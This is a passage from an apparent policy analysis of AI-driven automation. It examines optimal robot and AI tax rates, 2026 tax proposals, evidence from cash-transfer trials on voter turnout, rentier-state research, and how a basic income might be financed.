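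In this model, people who learn non-routine skills enter work that robots make more valuable. AI that also does non-routine work would remove that option. The tax also does little to offset falling robot prices. In the simplest version of the model, as long as people still do some routine tasks, the routine wage equals the cost of a robot plus the tax. A 5.1% tax raises that wage once, by 5.1%, while halving the cost of robots halves it. When robots do all the routine work, the best tax is zero because there is no routine wage left to raise.

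Costinot and Werning (2023) made fewer assumptions about how the economy works and relied more on estimates of how robots affect wages. They too arrived at a small positive tax, which MIT's *Should we tax robots?* calls modest. Lowering the tax may even be right as automation spreads and inequality grows.

In a working paper, Thuemmel (2018) found much the same pattern, with a positive tax that becomes negligible as robots get cheaper. In his published article, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023), the best policy is instead a subsidy while robots are expensive and a tax once they are cheap. Evidently the path over time depends on how an economist builds the model. The gains from taxing or subsidizing robots are small in both versions. In the later one, the government can get most of the available benefit by adjusting the income tax, and a separate rate for robots adds almost nothing.

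### When AI competes with office workers

The robots in these wage-gap models compete mainly with routine workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, instead model AI that competes more with cognitive workers than with manual ones. In their model, as long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, the best policy is to subsidise AI, because it narrows the pay gap by holding down cognitive wages. Once AI has pushed cognitive wages down far enough, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise manual work and traditional machinery.

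Growiec and colleagues place the reversal at the point where cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs, although strictly nobody in the model can change type. The mathematical condition is that manual workers would now gain by passing themselves off as cognitive workers. Paying everyone a basic income does not change the result. The model shows whether to tax or subsidise AI, but not at what rate.

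This threshold is in the labour market. Crossing it changes which policy a government should want, but the model has no tax rate at which the economy shifts from one state to another.

The timing also conflicts with the argument in *Position* for taxing AI early. A government that followed Growiec and colleagues, or Thuemmel's later article, would subsidise automation in the early years. It would then have to replace the subsidy with a tax after cognitive workers had lost much of their bargaining power and companies had got used to the money.

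### The case against taxing automation

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods, but should let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then redistribute through taxes on what people earn and buy. Robots and AI are goods of this kind. The theorem assumes that the government can tax each kind of work at its own rate, even when two kinds pay the same. Guerreiro and colleagues drop that assumption and reach a different answer.

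Similar reasoning explains why the models give such low rates. A very small tax causes almost no loss to society, because it affects only tasks that a machine and a person could do at nearly the same cost to the firm. If the government doubles the tax, it keeps about twice as many tasks with people and the average loss on each task also doubles, so the total loss is about four times as large. The benefit to workers grows only roughly in proportion to the tax, so the loss soon exceeds the benefit.

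The tax base is also hard to define. To enforce the tax that Acemoglu and colleagues propose, officials would have to know which tasks people do comparatively well. Marwala (2018), in *On Robot Revolution and Taxation*, found no easy way to separate robots from other machines and concluded that taxing robots is the same as raising corporate tax. If he is right, the tax would do little for employment, because a profit tax with full deductions doesn't change a firm's decision to automate. AI is no easier to define. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity used to produce ordinary search results counts as AI use if developers later train models on data from those searches.

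Critics also expect such a tax to slow economic growth and wage growth. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, disputes a related MIT report's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and argues that taxing machinery more would significantly lower wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument about supermarket self-checkouts leaves out the useful work the cashiers go on to do. This objection is weaker if AI can also do their next jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that inventors who work on automation could have worked on technology that makes people more useful. In that case, a tax would change the direction of research as well as its pace.

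### Evidence from tax breaks

South Korea has come closest to testing an automation tax. Its policy, often called the first robot tax, reduced a tax break for firms that invest in automation rather than taxing robots. Faivre and Cen report that an evaluation suggested the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because cutting a tax credit acts like a small tax. If a credit covered 5% of a machine's price, for example, abolishing it would raise what the firm pays by about 5.3%. The Korean policy therefore provides some evidence about tax rates of a few percent on industrial automation, but none about rates of several hundred percent on AI.

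In the United States, by contrast, a larger tax break for machines went with more jobs, at least locally. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato on US counties where local industries gained more or less from faster depreciation. Counties at the 75th percentile of this gain had 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment than counties at the 25th, with no change in wages. Some of the additional jobs may have come at the expense of other counties.

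The two results may be compatible, because the American tax break covers almost all equipment, including delivery vans that need drivers, while the Korean one was specifically for automation. This fits the distinction between taxing capital and taxing automation, but it also means a badly defined automation tax could reduce employment.

### Proposals in 2026

In August 2026, Bill Gates revived his 2017 proposal for a robot tax and extended it to AI tokens. He hopes the tax will "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and pay for retraining and a stronger safety net (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots and AI tokens*). He would exempt uses that make medicine or education cheaper. He accepts some inefficiency to keep people employed, and says his critics overlook the value of work to individuals and society.

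Gates complains that employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually write off a robot immediately. Firms deduct wages immediately too, so the difference is the payroll tax. Employers and workers together pay 15.3% on most American wages, which suggests an AI tax of about 15% if parity is the goal. Gates's case for replacing lost revenue is more open to dispute. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. But that result depends on other people earning more as robots spread.

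In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research published a report by the Oxford professor Ben Ansell that proposes an international token tax. According to The National, Ansell concludes that Britain could not easily act alone, because British firms would pay a tax that their foreign rivals escaped. Britain would also have to ask American and Chinese companies to accept continuous audits for its benefit. If the token tax fails, Ansell suggests taxing unearned gains from AI. His main concern is public revenue in an ageing country, not the pace of automation.

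American politicians have mostly proposed taxing the infrastructure behind AI. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a draft from Senator Ron Wyden that would end the immediate deduction for data centres and tax their operators' receipts. A bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, H.R. 10102, would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. This would add one cent to the cost of an AI task that used a kilowatt-hour, which is trivial next to a $40 wage. H.R. 10044 would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would take company shares for a public fund.

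All of these were bills or drafts in mid-August 2026. Virginia's lawmakers, however, have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They also note that, unlike most other AI legislation in Congress, tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation.

The longest list of options is in Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in October. Four of the 34 would fall on employers who automate: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers. Others would fall on data centres, chips, data or AI companies. Ramzanali recommends no single approach. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A higher tax on profits would therefore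 raise nothing for now from these companies, which are central to concerns about AI and political influence, though it would reach suppliers such as Nvidia.

### Measured against AI's cost advantage

The table shows the main rates applied to the full cost of using AI on the $40 task. The last column is based on the assumption that this cost falls by a factor of five each year.

| Basis for the rate | Rate | A person keeps the task if AI costs at least | Delay |
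|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, decade from 2038 | 0.6% | Almost $40 | 1 day |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, decade from 2018 | 5.1% | $38 | 11 days |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, automation tax alone | 10.15% | $36 | 22 days |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, with a lower tax on labour | 13.07% | $35 | 28 days |
| Parity with the US payroll tax | 15.3% | $35 | 32 days |
| Break-even when AI costs $4 | 900% | $4 | 17 months |

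The highest rate from these models is about a seventieth of the rate needed to keep a person on the $40 task when AI can do it for $4. The low rates are consistent with the models' logic. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, an automation tax is worthwhile because the last tasks firms automate save them very little. When AI saves $36 on a $40 task, the same logic favours letting the firm automate.

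A much higher rate would need a different justification. Preserving human influence could justify one, but these models don't account for it. The models evaluate a tax by its effects on what people consume, how much they work and, in some cases, the public services they receive. They also assume that the government pursues everyone's welfare regardless of workers' bargaining power, an assumption that gradual disempowerment calls into doubt. Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to including human influence. They note in a footnote that joblessness affects families, communities and political behaviour, and that counting these effects would strengthen the case for raising employment, but they omit the effects because they are hard to quantify.

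A 900% tax on a $4 task comes to $36. As a corrective tax, it would be justified only if keeping a person on the task were worth $36 to the rest of society, or 90% of what the firm pays for the work. Ramzanali lists checking concentrated power as one purpose of taxing AI, but nobody has yet estimated how much power a given tax would check.

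## Whether cash transfers change political participation

A cash transfer can slow disempowerment only if recipients use it to resist, and voting is the form of resistance that researchers can measure best. People without work vote much less. In Finland's 2017 municipal elections, about 63% of employed people voted, compared with 36% of unemployed people (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024, *Policy feedback and voter turnout*). If lack of money causes much of that gap, a transfer should narrow it, and a larger transfer should narrow it further.

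### How money might turn into votes

The simplest explanation is that politics takes time and money. Voting takes little of either, but following the news and going to meetings take up evenings, and someone behind on the rent has more urgent things to think about. Political scientists call this the resource model. It implies that the effect of a transfer depends on its size, not on who pays it.

Other explanations depend on how people get the money. A claimant who has to report her job applications to an official, and can lose her benefit if she misses a target, may conclude that the government gives orders and doesn't listen. An unconditional payment could lead her to trust officials more and think her vote counts. Hirvonen and colleagues call these interpretive effects. Some scholars instead expect supervision to draw claimants into public life.

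Recipients also have a stake in the programme and may vote to defend it, or they may feel grateful and vote for whoever they think is paying for it. Gratitude could raise turnout too, but the extra votes would help the government already in office, which is little use if people need to resist what that government is doing.

### A thousand dollars a month in the United States

The most direct test of whether money itself changes political participation is a trial by the non-profit OpenResearch. Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 low-income American adults $1,000 a month for three years, and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The researchers set out their analysis beforehand in *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*. They checked voter registration and turnout in official records, surveyed both groups repeatedly and held five rounds of interviews.

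*The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* (2024), by David Broockman and co-authors, reports that cash transfers had no effect on political participation. The results rule out an effect as large as the usual correlation between income and turnout would predict. Trust in government and support for democracy did not change either, and policy views mostly stayed the same.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the payments reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and recipients' other income by about $1,800 a year. After subtracting that loss and the $600 paid to the control group, recipients were still about $9,600 a year better off than the control group. Broockman noted when he announced the results that resource theories would predict a big rise in political participation, because recipients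 had both more money and more time.

The interviews suggest why the transfers didn't change political participation. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, almost every recipient said the money had not changed their political involvement. Those who became more active often gave other reasons. One had made a friend while volunteering at a health clinic, and the friend introduced her to politically active people. People who avoided politics complained of anger and division, or said they had no mental energy left for it. Some in both groups lacked time or energy, but extra cash evidently didn't solve that for many of them.

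Recipients did not become more favourable to cash transfers, and some told interviewers that other people would misuse the money. There is also some evidence that they came to see work as more important. This weakens the hope that people who receive a transfer will defend it, although these recipients had no public programme to defend.

The trial does not rule out a small effect. If half of all participants vote, a simple comparison of 1,000 people with 2,000 has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points, so a true increase of 3 points would often be statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for past voting would make the estimate more precise, but probably not enough to detect an effect of one or two points.

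It also tests only some of the channels. Recipients knew the money did not come from the government, so they had no new reason to trust officials or thank a politician.

### Removing the conditions in Finland

Finland's trial did nearly the reverse, changing the conditions but barely changing most recipients' income. From January 2017 to December 2018, the state paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of a benefit worth about the same. Those who found a job kept the €560 on top of their wages, and those who stopped looking for one generally kept it too.

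Hirvonen and colleagues matched 655 recipients and about 54,000 people in the control group to electronic voting records. In the municipal elections of April 2017, four months into the trial, turnout was 2.9 percentage points higher among recipients. The standard error was 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from just below zero to about 6 points. On its own, this is suggestive but weak evidence that the transfers raised turnout.

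The stronger result concerns people who sometimes vote. The researchers used age, education, income and similar facts to predict how likely each person was to vote. Among the middle half, the basic income raised turnout by 6.5 percentage points (interval roughly 1 to 12). They found no effect in the quarter least likely to vote or the quarter most likely to. Studies of get-out-the-vote campaigns have found the same pattern. One possible explanation is a threshold effect, in which a little more trust in politics is enough to persuade someone who is undecided about voting but not someone who never votes.

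The effect on the middle group was still 4.9 points in the parliamentary election of April 2019, after the payments had ended. By the municipal elections of 2021 it had fallen to 3.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Turnout rose by 5.4 points among recipients who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017, and did not rise among those employed for that long. If extra income had caused the increase, it should have appeared mainly among recipients who found work, so the result does not support the resource model. The comparison is weak, though, because the difference between the two groups is not statistically significant and much of that employment came after the April vote.

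The transfers may instead have increased trust. In a survey near the end of the trial, recipients' trust in parliament was 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and their sense of having been able to influence social issues was 0.23 standard deviations higher. Only 28% of recipients and 20% of the control group responded, so respondents may not have been typical. When Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the full population, the increase in trust in parliament and politicians remained among the middle group of voters, but the increase in their sense of influence did not.

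In practice, the change in conditions was smaller than it sounds. Many recipients applied for supplements, such as one for children, that still required them to look for work. In the first year, recipients averaged 97 days on labour-market programmes, compared with 110 in the control group. A 6.5-point effect from such a mild change could mean that people respond strongly to how officials treat them. With only 655 recipients, chance could also easily have inflated the estimate.

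The trial was a very expensive way to raise turnout, though that was not its purpose. Its net cost was about €5.5 million, and an increase of 2.9 points among 2,000 people is 58 extra voters, or about €95,000 each. Removing conditions but ending the payments when people find work would cost much less, and Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that this might be the part worth copying.

### Alaska's larger and smaller dividends

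Alaska is the best place to test whether the size of a transfer matters, because the state's dividend changes from year to year. The money arrives about a month before election day. In *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout*, James, Rivera and Smith (2025) estimate that a dividend 10% larger, or about $190 more, raises turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points. The young and the poor respond most. Their 2022 working paper found little evidence that the cash made it practically easier to vote. It seemed to work by making people less apathetic.

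Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared Alaska with the other states before and after the first dividend, which was $1,000. Turnout in the 1982 election was 8.3 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison, or 18.2 points higher once she adjusted for population, unemployment and other differences, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. Because only one state paid a dividend, the estimate also includes the effects of anything else unusual about Alaskan politics at the time. When Loeffler used data on individuals instead of state totals, the effect was 15.3 points in the first election, but over longer periods it was no longer significant after she adjusted for conditions in each state.

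The Alaskan figures are also hard to reconcile with the American trial. At 1.4 points for every $190, an extra $9,600 a year would raise turnout by an implausible 70 points or so. Either the effect levels off at higher amounts, or something other than the cash raises turnout in Alaska. The dividend may have this effect because it reaches everybody in the same month, just before an election, and comes from the government that people are about to vote on. In a year with a large dividend, Alaskans presumably talk about it, and people who would not have voted may hear their neighbours discussing who deserves the credit. The 1,000 people in the trial received private gifts, so none of this could happen among them.

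### Windfalls, lost wages and childhood

Evidence from other changes in income mostly suggests small effects. Geys and Sørensen found that winning the lottery in the years just before an election made Norwegians 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote. *Income changes do not influence political involvement in panel data* (2022) followed people over time in nine surveys from six countries and found few significant short-term effects. *The Effect of Income on Turnout* describes recent research on windfalls as finding no effect. If these studies are right, most of the gap in political participation between rich and poor people reflects lasting differences between them, such as education or upbringing, which a payment in adulthood does little to change.

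For people replaced by AI, the effect of losing income is more relevant than the effect of gaining it. *Making Unequal Democracy Work* (Schafer 2021) found that in northern Italy, turnout fell by 3 percentage points among people whose household stopped earning any taxable income. A transfer might reverse the drop if the lost money caused it, but might recover less if people stopped voting because they had lost the colleagues, union meetings and daily routine that came with the job.

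Payments to the Eastern Cherokee in North Carolina suggest that the effect of extra income on voting depends heavily on a person's age when the family receives it. After a casino opened on tribal land, the tribe shared part of the profits among all adult members, about $4,700 a year each. Household income in the study had averaged around $27,000 before the payments. Randall Akee and three co-authors found that the money did not change how often parents voted. But children from the poorer half of families became 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to vote as adults than similar people whose families did not have the extra income during their adolescence (VoxEU, *Low voter turnout*).

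This is the largest effect of a sustained payment in any of these studies, though it comes from a single community and the range is wide. The effect also takes many years to appear. If a claims handler loses her job at 45 and receives a similar payment, her own voting may not change, and any effect on her ten-year-old's voting could not appear for another eight years.

### Votes for whoever is in office

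A transfer that made recipients loyal to the government would weaken resistance even if it raised turnout. The best-known evidence for such loyalty came from Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children went to school and attended health checks. The government chose at random which villages would join first. Ana De La O reported in 2013 that turnout in the 2000 presidential election was 7% higher in those villages and the ruling party's vote share 9% higher. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later reanalysed the experiment with corrected data and found no effect on support for the ruling party. Loeffler also treats the original findings as refuted.

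Uganda's government invited groups of young people to apply for grants to start small businesses. It chose 265 of 535 eligible groups at random and gave them nearly $400 per member. Christopher Blattman, Mathilde Emeriau and Nathan Fiala found that recipients became more likely to join, campaign for and vote for opposition parties. They argue that people with an income of their own no longer needed favours from the ruling party, so they could oppose it openly.

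This kind of effect would help people resist disempowerment, but it came from a single grant that helped recipients earn their own living. The government could not take that income away by stopping a payment. Someone who lived on a monthly transfer, with no prospect of paid work, would not be independent in the same way.

The American trial found a milder effect on attitudes to people in office. Recipients felt warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. They also rated their own and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood judge everyone a little more kindly. Recipients did not vote more often, so their warmer feelings are unlikely to have helped any governor much.

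### Does the amount matter?

The main results show no sign that larger payments have larger effects. The second column gives the additional annual income where a comparable figure exists.

| Study | Additional income | Who received it | Change in turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| James and colleagues, Alaska | $190 | All residents | +1.4 points in elections for governor |
| Hirvonen and colleagues, Finland | Little, unless they found work | Unemployed people | +2.9 points on average, +6.5 among occasional voters |
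| Akee and co-authors, Eastern Cherokee | About $4,700 per adult | All adult members of the tribe | None among parents, +10 to 20 points among children from poorer families |
| Broockman and co-authors, United States | About $9,600 | Low-income adults | No detectable effect |
| Geys and Sørensen, Norway | Lottery prizes of varying size | Lottery winners | +1.6 to 1.9 points |

The largest regular payment had no detectable effect on political participation, while one of the clearest increases came from a trial in which most recipients got almost no extra money. A study cited by Hirvonen and colleagues also found that payments of only about $35 a month were associated with higher turnout in Maricá, a Brazilian municipality.

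Comparisons within a single programme, however, link larger payments to higher turnout. This holds for Alaska's dividend, and Loeffler cites research by Galiani and co-authors in which conditional payments raised turnout only when they were relatively large. So the amount may matter once people see the money as coming from the government.

Some of the other explanations for the clash can be checked against each other. Broockman's recipients knew that their payments would stop after three years, which might explain why they didn't change their habits. But the Cherokee payments had no such end date and the parents didn't vote more either, while the Finns, whose payments lasted only two years, apparently did. Differences in measurement don't explain it, since both the Finnish and the American trials used official records. (Self-reports may well matter in Uganda, where the researchers had to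 rely on what people said about their politics.)

Differences between the recipients might explain more. If transfers only affect occasional voters, a trial will find little effect among people who nearly always vote or never vote. Age might also matter, since Cherokee parents and children responded so differently. Poverty is a less clear explanation, because it seems to increase the response in Alaska, but the American trial also recruited people on low incomes.

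That leaves the source of the money and the conditions attached to it as the most plausible reasons. This would fit Meadows's ranking of rules well above numbers, because whether a claimant has to report to an official is a rule and the size of her payment is a number. But the evidence that the rule matters comes mainly from 655 Finns. In a better test, researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, which would get a high or low government payment with or without conditions. They could then measure the effects of payment size and conditions in the same place at the same time.

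These studies also don't reveal a threshold in payment size. They could easily have missed one, because none of the regular payments was enough to replace a full-time wage. Even $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, is less than the roughly $15,000 a year that a full-time job pays at the US federal minimum wage. A payment large enough to let people refuse any job, or spend months organising a strike or a campaign, might have effects that smaller payments don't.

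### What a small trial cannot show

A trial compares recipients with people who did not receive the money, so it misses effects that would appear only if nearly everyone received it. A thousand scattered recipients are too few to found a party or to make a candidate change a manifesto to win their votes. In Granovetter's threshold model, people join a protest once enough others have. A transfer that made everyone slightly more willing to protest could therefore start a movement, even where a trial would have found only a few more people at meetings. It could also stall because too few people were willing to join next.

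The recipients also lived in a society that still needed their work, and the Finns could take a job if the payments stopped. The trials tested payments as a supplement to ordinary working life, not as the replacement that people displaced by AI would need. No experiment can put a few thousand people in that position while everyone around them goes on working.

Even a real increase in turnout would shift the balance of votes only slightly. Suppose a fifth of eligible voters have lost their jobs to AI and vote at the Finnish unemployed rate of 36%, while everyone else votes at 63%. These displaced workers would cast 12.5% of all votes. Raising their turnout by 2.9 percentage points would increase that share to 13.4%, and matching everyone else's turnout would increase it to 20%.

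Voting also matters less once people lose the leverage their work gave them. Even if all displaced workers voted, every party on the ballot could still rely on the AI industry for growth and tax revenue, and offer much the same rules on automation.

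## Who pays for the transfers, and what that does to citizens' power

A claims handler who earns $50,000 a year might pay $12,000 of it in tax, money her government needs and would lose if she stopped working. Once AI has replaced her and she depends on a transfer of $1,000 a month, the government would save $12,000 a year by cutting her off.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that redistribution shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state. A transfer replaces lost wages only as long as the state keeps paying, and AI also gives the state less reason to serve its citizens. Under such a system, Kulveit and colleagues write, "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". They add that a government that needs little from ordinary people can roll back their civil liberties with fewer consequences for itself. On this view, a larger transfer could weaken citizens further,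 because they would have more to lose by opposing whoever pays it.

People with neither a wage nor a transfer would be even weaker, so this is a reason not to rely on transfers alone, but hardly a reason not to pay them. A larger payment can also reduce dependence. Someone who receives $2,000 a month and lives on $1,500 would save a year's living costs in three years, and could then risk displeasing the government for a while.

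### What oil states show

The argument comes from research on rentier states, whose governments live mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, write that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the government can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The historian Charles Tilly described the opposite case, in which rulers who needed taxes and soldiers had to become more responsive to the people who supplied them. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would depend on their profits as some rentier states depend on oil.

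Michael Ross tested the link in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, after he allowed for income and other differences. The pattern held outside the Middle East, and he found some evidence that low taxes were part of the reason.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil producers may have differed from other countries long before they found oil. They compared each country with itself over time, using records that go back to 1800 for some countries. Countries that came to rely more on oil and minerals did not become less democratic, and in some tests they became more democratic.

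Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and kept profits that foreign companies had previously taken. If they are right, large AI profits would not create a rentier state as long as they stayed in private hands. The danger they describe would start when the government began to live on those profits, through a tax or through ownership. (Private profits can still buy influence by lobbying, so leaving them alone is no protection either.)

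Most of this research is about autocracies that failed to become democratic. It provides much less evidence on whether a democracy would decay once it no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

Kuwaiti citizens may be the closest existing parallel to people whom AI has replaced. They pay no income tax, foreigners do most of the private-sector work, and the state employs most of the Kuwaitis who have jobs. Even so, they elected an assertive parliament for decades. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years, with little open resistance.

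### Does paying tax make people watch the government?

Field experiments avoid the problem of comparing very different countries. In Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java, Laura Paler (2013) ran an information campaign with 1,863 people. She randomly encouraged some to think of the district's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. The tax group was more willing to monitor the budget and act against incumbent politicians. Learning how the district spent its money made the windfall group more active too, so some of the difference came from a lack of information.

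Jonathan Weigel (2020) studied a property tax campaign in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where hardly anyone had paid the tax before. The provincial government sent collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Political participation, which Weigel measured by whether people attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government, rose by about 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. Participating took effort equivalent, on average, to a day's household income. If only the new taxpayers had responded, more than 40% of them would have had to start participating, so the collectors' visits probably also led some people who never paid to participate.

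Other experiments found no such effect. Brandon de la Cuesta and three co-authors reported in 2019 that people in Ghana and Uganda demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

These studies measure whether citizens watch their government. The burden-shifting argument also concerns whether the government needs its citizens, which none of the experiments tested. A homeowner in Kananga who refuses to pay tax withholds money the province wants, whereas someone who pays sales tax out of a state transfer only returns part of the government's own money. A visible tax on everyone might therefore keep people interested in public spending without giving them anything to withhold.

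### Norway and Alaska

Norway had been a democracy for generations when it struck oil in 1969. The state takes most of the oil profit, through a 78% tax on oil companies and its own stakes in the fields, and saves it in a fund that invests abroad. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits what they spend from the fund to its expected real return, currently estimated at 3% a year. The money goes into the national budget rather than directly to citizens. It covers roughly a quarter of that budget, and the public pays for much of the rest through ordinary taxes, including a 25% sales tax on most goods.

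A state can have a huge unearned income and remain accountable to its voters, as Norway does. But Norwegians still work and fund most of their government's spending, and AI might end both.

Alaska, by contrast, repealed its income tax in 1980 and paid residents their first dividend in 1982. The state constitution protects the principal of Alaska's oil fund, but an ordinary law set the dividend, using a formula based on the fund's earnings. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula gave nobody a right to the money, because the legislature had to approve it each year and the governor could veto it.

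Voters were angry, and Walker was trailing badly when he abandoned his re-election campaign in October 2018, although his deputy's resignation over inappropriate comments had also hurt him. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to pay the full dividend and to pay back what the state had withheld. In office, he tried to fund this by cutting services, including the state university. Opponents started a recall campaign, but it never reached the ballot. The legislature refused to pay the full dividend and settled on $1,606 for 2019.

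The formula is still law, but no legislature has followed it since Walker's veto. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, an election year, and $1,000 in 2025. It was also $1,000 in 1982, and prices have more than tripled since then.

This only partly supports the rentier account. Alaskans who received the money were not passive, and they voted for a man who promised to restore it. They failed because the state could balance its budget by cutting the dividend, cutting services or taxing incomes, and it cut the dividend first. In 2017 the state senate rejected an income tax under which high earners would have paid the most, whereas the smaller dividend cost every resident the same amount. The fund's constitutionally protected principal has survived, however, and the fund holds over $89 billion in total, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

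### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults, so paying each $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly 10% of its gross domestic product of about $32 trillion. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider a more generous payment of $15,000 a year to every person, including children. This would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all current federal spending apart from defence and interest.

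While most people have jobs, the gross cost overstates how much money the transfers redistribute. A worker who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no better or worse off. As AI replaces more workers, fewer people can pay for their own transfer, and the net cost approaches the full 10%.

Taxes on wages could not cover this for long if wages shrank. *Position* restates a formula from an earlier version of the work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

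(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. The table assumes ε is 0.5.

| Capital's share of income | Most that labour taxes can raise | Tax rate on wages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of GDP | 77% |
| 70% | 26% of GDP | 87% |
| 90% | 9.5% of GDP | 95% |

When capital receives 90% of income, even a 95% tax on wages could not pay for the basic income, let alone schools and hospitals. No government would try a rate that high, but it gives an upper limit on what a wage tax could raise.

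Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption in the period when AI does most of the work but people still buy most of what it makes. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, someone with $100 can buy $80 of goods, whether the $100 came from a salary or a share portfolio. Rich owners therefore pay the tax when they spend, but it doesn't discourage them from investing.

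If consumers keep spending about 70% of GDP, an additional consumption tax of about 14% would raise the necessary 10% of GDP. But recipients would pay the tax too, so their $12,000 would buy only about $10,500 of goods, and the government would still have to replace the tax revenue it had lost from wages.

At a later stage, AI systems might use resources for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing these systems to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest version, the best annual tax rate on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. At that rate, paying for transfers of $1,000 a month would require about $80 trillion of such capital. Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a government should take if it cares about its citizens' welfare, but they don't address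 why it would still care once it no longer needed its citizens.

### Would growth pay for it?

Growth from AI will not necessarily relieve public budgets, even if governments don't pay a basic income. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In a hypothetical country that taxes wages at 40% and capital income at 20%, a shift of 5% of national income from wages to capital would reduce tax revenue by 1% of national income.

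In the main scenario, machines take over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and output grows by 12%. If health care, education and similar services grow along with public demand, the deficit before interest rises by nearly 1% of output. If governments hold those services constant, the deficit falls by 1.5%. Foreign ownership weakens public finances further, because a country can't collect consumption tax, and possibly capital tax, on profits that go abroad. This is a serious problem for European countries if AI profits go mainly to American companies.

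The US estimates by Dynan and colleagues are more optimistic. In their most disruptive scenario, productivity growth rises by a full percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the gains go to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. Even so, federal debt after 30 years is 49% of GDP lower than it would otherwise be. The reduction would be 94% of GDP if those households received part of the gains as wages, because they pay about 26% of their income in tax on average but only about 15% of the new capital income.

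The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the American improvement also depends heavily on public spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, where debt falls by 39% of GDP, slower spending accounts for 30 of the 39 points. Both papers therefore imply that AI helps the budget mainly if governments let public spending lag behind the economy, and that a new payment worth 10% of GDP would require new taxes. The easiest saving would be to let the payment itself lag, as Alaska did.

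### Shares instead of payments

Public ownership would give a government a share of AI profits without a new tax every year. Korinek and Lockwood see it as insurance, because the shares would pay most if AI transformed the economy, which is when tax revenue from wages would collapse. The legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose work Faivre and Cen review, propose taxes that companies would pay in their own shares.

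Sanders put this idea into a bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or large AI models. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more and give them to the Treasury, so an investor who had owned 20% would then own 10%. The levy would also apply to any shares issued later, which would keep the public's stake at half.

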